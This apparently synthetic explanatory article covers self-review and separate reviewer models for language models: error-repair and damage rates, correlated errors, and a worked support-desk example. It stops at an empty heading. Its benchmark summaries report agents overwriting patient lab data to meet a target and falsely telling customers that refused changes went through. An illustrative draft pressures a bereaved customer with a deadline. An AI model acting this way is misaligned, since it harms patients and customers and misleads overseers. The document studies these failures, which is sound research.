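# Self-critique and separate reviewer agents for language models

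## What a review layer is and what it is meant to catch

A review layer is a step in which a model checks a language model's finished work before anyone relies on it. The reviewer, which can be the same model or a separate one, looks for faults and then accepts the work, rejects it or asks for changes. The faults of interest here are in work that does what the user asked but contradicts something said earlier, breaks the operator's stated values, or has slipped into a style nobody wanted. Whether the reviewer finds these faults depends a good deal on why they were missed the first time.

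### How a single pass loses a requirement

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on its context, which includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any results from tools such as a database lookup, and whatever the model has already written. The software picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats. The probabilities depend only on the context and the model's weights, which were fixed in training. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer. They generate this reasoning in the same way, and it becomes part of the context for the answer. A pass is one uninterrupted generation, including any reasoning.

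A model can therefore check a draft inside a single pass, if it happens to write the check down. But a long or demanding task fills the context with text that competes with any side requirement. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, measured this effect using formatting rules that a program can verify, such as a fixed closing phrase or a ban on commas. When prompts contained only a writing task and a formatting rule, three models obeyed the rule in 86% to 89% of cases. When five arithmetic word problems were added, they obeyed it in 67% to 72%. The models still followed bans well, but did worst on rules that require an action at the end of the answer. One model's compliance with the closing-phrase rule fell by 50 percentage points, though that figure is rough because there were only six prompts per type of rule. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, whereas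 the model has to produce a closing phrase hundreds of tokens after the instruction.

Putting the rule under its own heading and adding a one-sentence reminder at the end of the prompt brought compliance to 90% or more. The comparison somewhat overstates the reminder's effect, because the reworded prompts also dropped the original writing task. Even so, any reviewer should be measured against this result, since restating a rule adds only one sentence to the prompt, while a review requires at least one more model call.

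Restating works less well when there are many rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once for a short essay, and by 80 rules none produced an essay that obeyed them all. A model can fail this test even if it rarely breaks any given rule. If it followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, it would follow all of them in only 0.95^80, or under 2%, of its essays. A support agent may well have dozens of rules, and at that rate nearly every reply would break at least one. The survey *Instruction Capacity* (2026) lists other causes of decline: longer inputs, longer answers, an instruction's position in the list, and the course of a dialogue.

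A model can also break a rule without forgetting it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a stated rule. One agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. With no evidence, it decided that the lab results of 25 others looked like data entry errors and overwrote them. The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. When the models judged their own runs afterwards, they often called them unethical. Review looks more promising here than where a model lacks the ability to follow the rule, because the model could make the right judgement when asked.

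Customer service has many examples of both kinds of failure. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models on 41 business tasks in simulated company systems. The agents gave an answer in 2,304 runs and committed a violation in 918 of these, or 40%. False claims were the most frequent kind, found in 290 runs. Typically, the system refused a change and the agent told a customer or colleague that the change had gone through. Even the four best models committed violations in 22% to 24% of their runs. Every task contains a feature that can cause the agent to go wrong, so these are not rates for ordinary work.

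### One support reply with three faults

Suppose a broadband company runs a support agent on a language model. On Monday a customer returns a router, and the agent writes: "We confirm that we will refund the full €84 to your card within ten working days." On Thursday she asks where the money is. She mentions that her husband died last month, that he always dealt with the bills, and that she finds them confusing. The agent's task is to answer her question and offer the company's new loyalty plan. Its messages so far have all been formal. It now drafts this:

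> Router returns only get store credit, so no refund on this one, sorry! The €9 plan vanishes at midnight though, so I'd grab it now before you end up paying double. Easy peasy.

The draft answers the question and offers the plan, as the task required, so a check for only those two things would pass it.

The draft also denies a refund that Monday's message promised. This is an inconsistency, a conflict between an output and something already stated or on record. A reviewer needs Monday's message to find it, because the draft on its own states an ordinary returns policy. The reviewer also needs the refund record or the policy to fix it, because the message history doesn't show which statement is right, and Monday's promise may be the mistake. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which an agent told a customer that a return had been processed before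 it had determined whether policy allowed the refund route the customer wanted.

The reviewer also cannot accept the customer's account of what the company promised without checking it. In 12 of the 132 support cases in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, the customer misremembers a fact in a way that contradicts the record. Inconsistency also varies in degree. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on retail returns, scores each of the agent's turns for contradiction with any earlier turn, and separately scores how far contradictions have accumulated by that point.

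The midnight deadline pressures a bereaved customer who has just explained that bills confuse her. This is a principle violation, an output that a judge scores as breaking a stated principle. To catch it, the reviewer needs the principle, for instance "Do not use deadlines to sell to a customer who has disclosed a bereavement or difficulty with bills." It also needs the part of the conversation in which she disclosed these things, because the same sentence might be ordinary salesmanship if sent to somebody else. A written list of such principles is called a constitution, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method of 2022.

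"Easy peasy" is an example of tone drift, a change in register or manner over a long session that nobody asked for. If the company wants formal replies, a reviewer can tell from the style guide alone that the phrase is wrong. The reviewer needs the earlier messages to tell whether the tone has changed and whether the customer asked for something lighter. A company with a jokey house style would accept the phrase, though it might object to the timing.

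A reviewer that receives only the draft could therefore reasonably approve it. Giving the reviewer the whole conversation would supply the missing context, but the model was working from that same text when it made the mistake. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) puts working sessions at 50,000 tokens or more, compared with about 5,000 for a finished piece of work in a new session, and argues that the longer history anchors a model to its earlier decisions. A reviewer can often do without the history for a programming task, but needs it for the Thursday reply because it contains the evidence of the mistake.

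### The arrangements, and what differs between them

The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and determines when to accept its work. It also determines who reviews a draft and what that reviewer receives. Here are the main options, as applied to the support reply.

| Arrangement | What the reviewing call receives | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | There is no review; the agent sends its draft | Nothing |
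| Self-review in the same conversation | The whole conversation, then a request to check the draft | Role |
| Same model in a fresh context | The draft, plus whatever the operator attaches | Role and context, usually information |
| Cross-model review | As in a fresh context, but a different model reads it | Role, context and model, often information and tools |
| Several specialised reviewers | Each gets the draft and the material for one check: refund record, principles or style guide | Role and information for each reviewer, and the number of calls |

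Context means whether the reviewer reads the conversation that produced the work. Role is the job a model is instructed to do, which was helping the customer for the agent and is finding faults for a reviewer. Information is everything else the reviewer is given to read, such as the original request or the principles. Tools let the reviewer check things itself, by looking up the refund or, if the work is a program, by running the code. These can vary independently. An operator could give a fresh session of the same model a refund lookup, or give a stronger model from another developer only the draft. With only the draft, even a very good reviewer could not see the contradiction.

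Experiments rarely change only one thing at a time. For *Cross-Context Review*, Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (programs, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had one model review them under four conditions. In the first two, the model kept the full conversation history, and in one of these it did a second round of review. In the other two, it started a fresh session, once with the original request and the finished work, and once with only the finished work. A difference between ordinary self-review and the last condition could therefore come from losing the conversation or from losing the request.

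Later in the year, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviewers from two other developers and set out which comparisons are reasonably clean. The comparison that comes closest to changing only the model gives both models the finished work and nothing else. Even then, the reviewers differ in capability and run under different system instructions, so a better score for the outside model would not show that it did better because it was an outside model.

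### Counting catches and mistakes

Suppose the broadband company checks 100 drafts, of which 20 have a fault like those in the Thursday reply and 80 are sound. A reviewer flags 15 of the faulty drafts and 8 of the sound ones. Its recall, the share of faulty drafts that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The 8 sound drafts are false rejections, 10% of the 80. That 10% is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 8 out of 23, or 35%. A manager who reads every flagged draft will notice that 35% of them are sound, while 10% of all sound replies will reach customers late.

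Recall can also count errors instead of drafts, which is how Song counts it. The two counts differ when a reply has several errors. A reviewer that objects only to "Easy peasy" has full recall by drafts, because it flagged the reply, but it has caught only one of the three errors. If the agent then rewrites the reply in a formal register, the reply still denies the customer the refund she was promised and still gives her a midnight deadline.

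Flagging an output has no effect unless the output is then revised. A revision that makes a wrong output right is a repair, and one that makes a right output wrong is damage. Here, a repair would honour the refund, drop the deadline and restore the formal tone. Suppose another draft correctly tells a customer that her return earns store credit, but the reviewer, which has her complaint but no access to the policy, insists on a refund. The revised reply then makes a false promise, which is damage. If revision repairs 10 of the 15 faulty drafts that the reviewer flagged and damages 3 of the 8 sound ones it flagged, the number of faulty drafts falls from 20 to 13. A report that gives only the final accuracy would show a gain of 7 points and omit that three customers got a worse answer than the first draft would have given them.

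### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 show how much a review layer depends on where the reviewer gets its information. One of them, Self-Refine, uses the same model M to draft, criticize and revise. Given a task x, the model writes a draft, y₀ = M(x). It then writes feedback on the draft, f₁ = M(x, y₀), and uses that feedback to write a revision, y₁ = M(x, y₀, f₁). The feedback and revision steps repeat until the output stops changing or the loop reaches a set number of rounds. The method requires no retraining, so *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies it among methods that improve answers by using extra computation at the time of answering. In the original tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loop beat direct generation by 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task.

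*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term intrinsic self-correction for loops like this one, which receive no test results or right answers. But the prompts can still add new information. One task was to write coherent text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5, the loop raised the share of words covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, a single pass covered 81.8%. Running the loop on those drafts lowered coverage to 75.1% and took seven calls to the model instead of one.

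This is one task out of several, so it does not explain the rest of Self-Refine's gains. It does suggest that a fair test for the support desk would give the agent and the reviewer the same instructions. If only the reviewer's instructions mention earlier promises, a better reply after review may be due entirely to that extra instruction.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that retries a task after failing it. An evaluator, which can be a program or a model, scores each attempt. If the attempt failed, a model reads the record of it and the score, then writes a short lesson. The lesson goes into a memory that holds one to three lessons, and the agent starts again with that memory in its context.

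In one text-based household simulation, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, but took the mug to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. After failing, it wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second trial, it went to desk 1 first, took the mug, switched on the lamp and completed the task.

The main results were strong for their time. Given up to 12 trials, the method completed 130 of 134 household tasks, and it gained 20 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On HumanEval, a set of small Python programming problems, it solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 in one pass. In each case, the method used information beyond the model's opinion of its own work. The household simulator returned the result of each action, and a simple rule triggered a lesson when the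 agent repeated itself or took more than 30 actions. For HotPotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the known correct answer, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, and a computer ran them.

The programming tests are the most instructive of the three signals because they were sometimes wrong. On HumanEval, 40% of the Python programs that failed the model's own tests were correct. These false alarms did limited harm, since the agent could notice that the test was wrong and leave the program alone. Faulty programs that passed did more harm, because the loop stopped and submitted them. About 1% of the passing programs were wrong on HumanEval, but about 16% were wrong on MBPP, another set of Python problems, where Reflexion scored 77.1% and a single attempt scored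 80.1%.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the parts of the loop separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. One pass of GPT-4 solved 60%. Adding both tests and written lessons raised that to 68%. With tests alone it stayed at 60%, and with lessons alone it fell to 52%. The rise and the fall are each only four programs, so the figures are only suggestive, but the paper's explanation for the fall is plausible: without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already right and kept editing it, so the damage, in the sense above, outweighed the repairs.

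The loop is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) runs it with a memory of at most three lessons and an evaluator that scores the agent after each action. The loop suits a smart home because results are easy to check, such as whether a lamp is on or off. A support desk has fewer such signals. Looking up a refund is close to running a programming test, but no test fails when a reply pressures a grieving customer, and the desk cannot undo the effect on her before trying again.

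Huang and colleagues found that models reasoned worse after correcting themselves without outside signals, but noted that a model may be able to tell that a response is inappropriate even if it struggles to find errors in its own reasoning. On that view, the midnight deadline and "Easy peasy" should be the easier problems to catch in the Thursday reply. A model seems more likely to miss the broken refund promise both when writing the reply and when reviewing it, because finding it requires comparing two messages and a record.

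## When a second look can help: the probability argument

As a writer model improves, it produces fewer wrong drafts for a reviewer to repair and more right drafts for the reviewer to damage. A reviewer that helps a weak model can therefore make a strong model's output worse. If every draft is either right or wrong, four rates determine the outcome.

### Accuracy after one review

Let a be the share of drafts that are right after the first pass, r the reviewer's recall, and f its false rejections as a share of the right drafts. Revision repairs a flagged wrong draft with probability c and damages a falsely rejected one with probability d. Accuracy after the review is then

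a′ = a − a·f·d + (1 − a)·r·c

The middle term is the damage and the last term is the repair.

Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of wrong drafts (r = 0.6) and 10% of right ones (f = 0.1), and revision repairs half of the flagged wrong drafts (c = 0.5) and damages 30% of the flagged right ones (d = 0.3). If the writer is right 80% of the time, 1,000 drafts include 200 wrong ones, of which the reviewer flags 120 and revision repairs 60. The reviewer also flags 80 of the 800 right drafts, and revision damages 24 of them. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83.6%. If the writer is right 95% of the time, revision repairs only 15 of the 50 wrong drafts and damages an average of 28.5 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.65%.

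Review improves accuracy when (1 − a)·r·c is greater than a·f·d, or equivalently when a is below rc/(rc + fd). Here that break-even point is 0.30/0.33, or about 91%. For the writer with 95% accuracy, even a reviewer that caught every wrong draft would lower accuracy to 94.65%, because revision would still repair only half of them. Halving the false rejections, with recall unchanged, would bring accuracy to just over 95%.

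Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows that review helps only if the share of wrong drafts repaired (rc) is more than a/(1 − a) times the share of right drafts damaged (fd), where a is the writer's accuracy. That factor is 3 for a writer at 75% and 19 for one at 95%. So at 95%, review that damages more than about 5% of right drafts does net harm even if it repairs every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula and adds that c, the chance of repair, is near zero when the reviewer flags a fact the model never learned and does not supply the right value.

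Published results often don't show these rates. Huang and colleagues found that one round of self-correction reduced GPT-4's right answers from 191 to 183 on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. As Reitich points out, only 9 answers were wrong initially, so the model may have repaired none and damaged 8, or repaired all 9 and damaged 17. A review that repaired none would be useless, while one that repaired all 9 would find every error but change right answers far too readily.

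Even a count of individual answers can mislead, because answers are usually marked by a program that scores a response as wrong if it cannot find an answer in the text. A revision that merely puts the answer in a form the program can read then looks like a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated this effect from real changes of answer. In five tests on two very large models, self-revision appeared to raise accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but among questions where the program could read both the original and revised answers, the net gain was exactly zero. For small models, the same effect could make revision look helpful or harmful depending on the prompt.

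### Repeated rounds

If the four rates stay fixed, each further round applies the same formula to the previous round's accuracy:

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − rc − fd)·aₜ + rc

Accuracy stops changing when repairs equal damage, at rc/(rc + fd), which is also the break-even point. In the example, each round closes a third of the remaining gap to 91%. Over three rounds, the weaker writer goes from 80% to 83.6%, 86.0% and 87.6%, while the stronger one goes from 95% to 93.65%, 92.7% and 92.1%. With more rounds, both approach 91%.

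Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this recurrence with two rates instead of four in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their "confidence level" is the chance that a right answer stays right, or 1 − fd, and their "critique score" is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, or rc. They estimated both from a single round, predicted the next rounds and compared the predictions with five actual rounds, in which the model saw the question again along with its last answer. Across eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets, the predicted curves followed the measured ones closely. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B, a small open model, to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged to the same level each time. Asking the same model "Are you sure?" made it abandon right answers, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell toward a lower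 limit.

The fit is good evidence that the recurrence describes repeated self-correction on short questions with definite answers. It is weaker evidence that the rates are constant, because Yang and colleagues checked that directly only for Llama3-8B. They also judged the fit by comparing plotted curves, and ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset.

### Why the rates change

The repair rate will probably fall with each round, even if the reviewer stays equally good, because review tends to repair the easy faults first. Suppose that, of 100 wrong drafts, 50 have a fault that review repairs 60% of the time and 50 have a fault it can never repair. The first round repairs 30 drafts. Of the 70 still wrong, only 20 are repairable, and the second round repairs 12, or 17% of the 70. The third repairs about 8% of what is left. The recurrence holds exactly for a single question with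 fixed rates, but applying it to a whole dataset assumes that this change in the mix of faults has little effect.

In some experiments the effect seems to be large. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), up to five rounds of self-revision brought almost no gain after the first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model stopped improving after one round, having corrected 20% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round and corrected 68% and 61% of theirs. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to fix, such as setting up the problem wrongly. If so, the 95% writer in the example would do worse than the formula suggests, because r and c would also be lower for its remaining errors.

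The rates also depend on which model is helping which. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after seeing another model's worked solution. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers and damaged 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and damaged 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The difficulty of the problems mattered too. When Reitich predicted accuracy at a single level of complexity, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points using rates averaged over all problems and 3.8 points using rates measured at each level. A support desk that measured its reviewer on routine billing questions could therefore badly misjudge how the reviewer handles complaints.

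Revision that normally raises accuracy can lower it when the revising model is given an altered version of the problem. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models that revised every answer, regardless of the reviewer's verdict. Under normal conditions on GSM8K, one round of revision repaired 42.3% of wrong answers and damaged 2.0% of right ones, and five rounds raised accuracy from 74% to 87.5%. The researchers then changed a number or condition in the revising model's copy of each problem, while the reviewer kept the original. With this change, revision damaged 78.6% of right answers, and five rounds cut accuracy from 70% to 11.6%.

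In one of these problems, the first draft gave the correct answer, $75, but only four of eight reviews accepted it. The revising model's copy of the problem said "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", so the model changed the answer to $40, which six of eight reviews accepted. The altered problem is an artificial test, but an operator could accidentally create the same situation by giving the revising model an outdated returns policy.

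Revising only the answers a reviewer rejects helps, but not always enough to make revision worthwhile. At the rates Wu and colleagues measured in the altered setting, revising every answer improves accuracy only if the writer starts below 29%. Their reviewer caught 63.6% of wrong answers and rejected 17.7% of right ones, so revising only the rejected answers would raise that threshold to about 59%, assuming that rejected answers are no easier to damage than others. The writer was already above it, at 70%. Their own method, which estimates after each round whether another is worthwhile, reached 72.2%, but the difference could be chance.

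In another run, accuracy rose from 45% to 87% over two rounds. The researchers began altering the problems in the third round, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth. If right answers are more likely to stay right than wrong ones are to become right, as Yang and colleagues found, the recurrence with fixed rates cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. An operator who estimated the limit from the first two rounds would have had no warning that accuracy would drop.

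### Several reviewers

Adding reviewers raises recall only if they miss different errors. If three reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, all three miss only 0.4³, or 6.4%. But if 30% of errors are invisible to all of them, each reviewer can still miss 40% overall by missing one in seven of the visible errors. If their misses among the visible errors are independent, together they miss 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³, or 30.2%. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would miss nearly all of these too.

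Adding reviewers also increases false rejections. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of correct drafts, and the operator revises a draft whenever any of them objects, 27.1% of correct drafts will be revised. The table still uses c = 0.5 and d = 0.3.

| When the draft goes for revision | Recall | False rejection | 80% writer ends at | 95% writer ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 60.0% | 10.0% | 83.6% | 93.7% |
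| Any of three objects, all errors independent | 93.6% | 27.1% | 82.9% | 89.6% |
| Any of three objects, 30% of faults invisible to all | 69.8% | 27.1% | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| At least two of three object, all errors independent | 64.8% | 2.8% | 85.8% | 95.8% |

Three reviewers with a combined recall of 93.6% do worse than one with 60%, because together they wrongly reject more good drafts. Requiring two objections before rejecting a draft is the only rule here that improves the results of a writer who is already right 95% of the time. This rule barely raises recall above that of a single reviewer. Almost all of its benefit comes from fewer false rejections, so it works only if the reviewers wrongly reject different drafts. If all three misread the same line of the style guide, they will reject the same good drafts, and voting will not help.

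*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their errors were correlated. The data included answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, averaged across pairs. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, respectively. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions and their ratings were compared with human ones for a subset.

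Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On HELM, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5 to 6. An operator that uses a reviewer model from another developer may therefore get less independence than it expects, especially if both models are accurate.

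The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of errors that a second model would miss. It applies directly to a reviewer that solves the problem itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If such a reviewer also gets half of the writer's wrong questions wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30% of the writer's errors. It would accept 17% if it picked among the wrong options at random. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to mark other models. This method overstated the accuracy of weaker models, most of all those from the same company as the marking model.

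The measure also treats all wrong options alike, so two models may agree because one option is more tempting, and it does not adjust for differences in question difficulty. A flawed question can also make models look wrong together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, and in at least one case the test itself was at fault. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from checking a support reply for a broken promise, where a reviewer may notice a mistake it could have made itself.

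Some evidence comes from forecasting rather than review. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If the models' errors are about equally large, averaging their three forecasts reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Part of that correlation must come from surprising events, which every forecaster fails to predict. For review, Song found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%, so a second review seems to add more when it comes from a different model.

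### When some errors matter more

The formula counts a draft as wrong if it has any fault, however minor. If revision fixed everything in the Thursday reply except "Easy peasy", the formula would show no improvement, even though the customer would be much better off.

Severity matters most when violations are rare. Suppose one reply in 200 puts improper pressure on a vulnerable customer, and the reviewer has the same four rates as before. In 1,000 replies, revision would repair 1.5 of the 5 violations and damage about 30 of the 995 sound replies. The company should switch the reviewer off if it cares only about accuracy, but review is worthwhile if a violation does more than about 20 times as much harm as a typical damaged reply. Most of the damaged replies would probably be clumsy or less helpful, and few would pressure anyone. In general, review is worthwhile when the harm from a violation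 divided by the harm from a damaged reply exceeds a·f·d/((1 − a)·r·c), where a is now the share of replies without a violation.

That threshold depends on the reviewer's recall for this violation, which is hard to measure because the violation is rare. If it occurs in one reply in 200, the company would have to read about 20,000 replies to find 100 violations.

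## Experiments in which a model checks its own work

The first careful measurements of self-review, in 2023, suggested that it usually made more answers wrong than it corrected. Huang and colleagues chose three tests on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction: GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. A model answered each question, wrote feedback on its answer, then used the feedback to answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions and all 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, but to save money, the researchers gave the other models a random 200 from each. The HotpotQA set had 100 questions.

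The earlier papers, including *Reflexion*, checked each attempt against an answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran this procedure with the key, then without it, so the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | After up to two rounds, with the answer key | After two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
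| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Because the answer key prevented right answers from being changed, even random guessing would have looked like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so picking at random among the untried options for each wrong answer would fix half of them within two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% by reviewing its own work, so nearly all of its gain could have come from the key.

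When GPT-3.5 reviewed its CommonSenseQA answers without the answer key, its score halved after one round, to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the wrong options, which are often relevant enough to the question that a request for a review can push the model toward one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it switched, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones.

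The evidence is weaker for the strongest model tested. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1 point lower on CommonSenseQA after two rounds, a difference of three answers and two answers on 200 questions each. Llama-2, an open model, lost more than 25 points on both.

Huang and colleagues also compared debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers, with a simple majority vote among independent answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%. A support desk can't easily take a vote among nine differently worded replies, but for questions with a definite answer, a review is worth the extra calls only if it is more accurate than a vote that uses the same number.

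### Prompt wording and temperature

Huang and colleagues questioned self-correction by asking why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied that a model sometimes gets a question wrong despite having the knowledge to get it right, so a second look can recover some of those answers. They attributed the 2023 losses to biased prompts and to temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

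In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When next prompted to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes live in other places too and switched to "tropical forest". When instead prompted to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

With neutral prompts and zero temperature, four models gained an average of 0.6 to 1.1 points across six tests. With the "find problems" wording, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 89.1% to 80.5% and Llama 3.1 8B from 73.8% to 62.1%. Wording therefore seems to explain much of the harm, but the gains with neutral prompts are small. GPT-3.5's improvement on CommonSenseQA, from 75.92% to 76.00%, is a difference of one question.

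Temperature explains less, since Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 at zero, and both lost accuracy. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a higher temperature hurt GPT-3.5's self-correction but had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's. A neutral prompt is not always safer either. Of the three prompts that Huang and colleagues gave Llama-2, the mildest lowered accuracy the least on GSM8K after one round and the most on CommonSenseQA.

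One side experiment suggests that some of the small gains come from reasoning that the first prompt could have asked for. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without writing out its reasoning. A review in which it reasoned before giving a verdict raised that to 75.92%, the same as its score in a single pass with reasoning. When the first answer already included reasoning, the same kind of review added seven correct answers out of 1,221 questions.

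A larger test in 2026 supports the point about wording but not the claim of a general gain. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* had 11 open models revise the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, under five different instructions. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more forcefully an instruction urged the model to switch its answer, the more the newly wrong answers outnumbered the corrected ones.

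Across all 29 models in that work, one round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. The gains could be large where the first answers were poor. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, although revision also made 19% of its correct answers wrong. A cautious rule can prevent any change. OLMo 3 7B had to state whether to keep or change each GSM8K answer, and the software kept the answer if the model gave no clear verdict. The same 533 answers were correct before and after the review, which required a second call for every question.

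### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed work up to May 2024 and traced many of the conflicting results to experimental design. They call a test unrealistic if the correction process uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as an answer key. They call it unfair if, as with Self-Refine, the reviewer gets instructions or tools that would also have improved the first draft. They also consider the revision step in Constitutional AI unfair, in which a model rewrote its harmful replies, because the first prompt had not told the model to avoid harm.

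Setting such tests aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which a model improved its own answers on general tasks through prompting alone. Models had trouble finding their mistakes. They could usually fix a mistake when given reliable feedback about it, but could seldom produce that feedback themselves. The exceptions were tasks that are much easier to check than to do. For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing an accurate list. Kamoi and colleagues also found that self-correction worked with reliable outside information, or after training on a large set of examples, often more than 100,000.

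More recent models show the same pattern. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT, a problem in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going down the list. Self-review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

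Self-checking worked less well on reasoning tasks without such a definite check. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of all questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%, so its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. It lost 38% of the answers it had first got right. In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and ended with a lower score.

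Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy each BBEH task was to verify. The ratings correlated fairly strongly (0.65) with the average gain from self-review. However, the raters were models, and the study did not compare self-review with a vote that used the same number of calls.

Checking the midnight deadline in the broadband company's Thursday reply seems closer to SAT than to Codenames, because the model has only two definite things to look for, a deadline and a bereavement. Checking the tone is closer to Codenames, because many phrasings would be acceptable. A model told to improve the wording may rewrite a reply that was already fine.

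### Wrong answers that become different wrong answers

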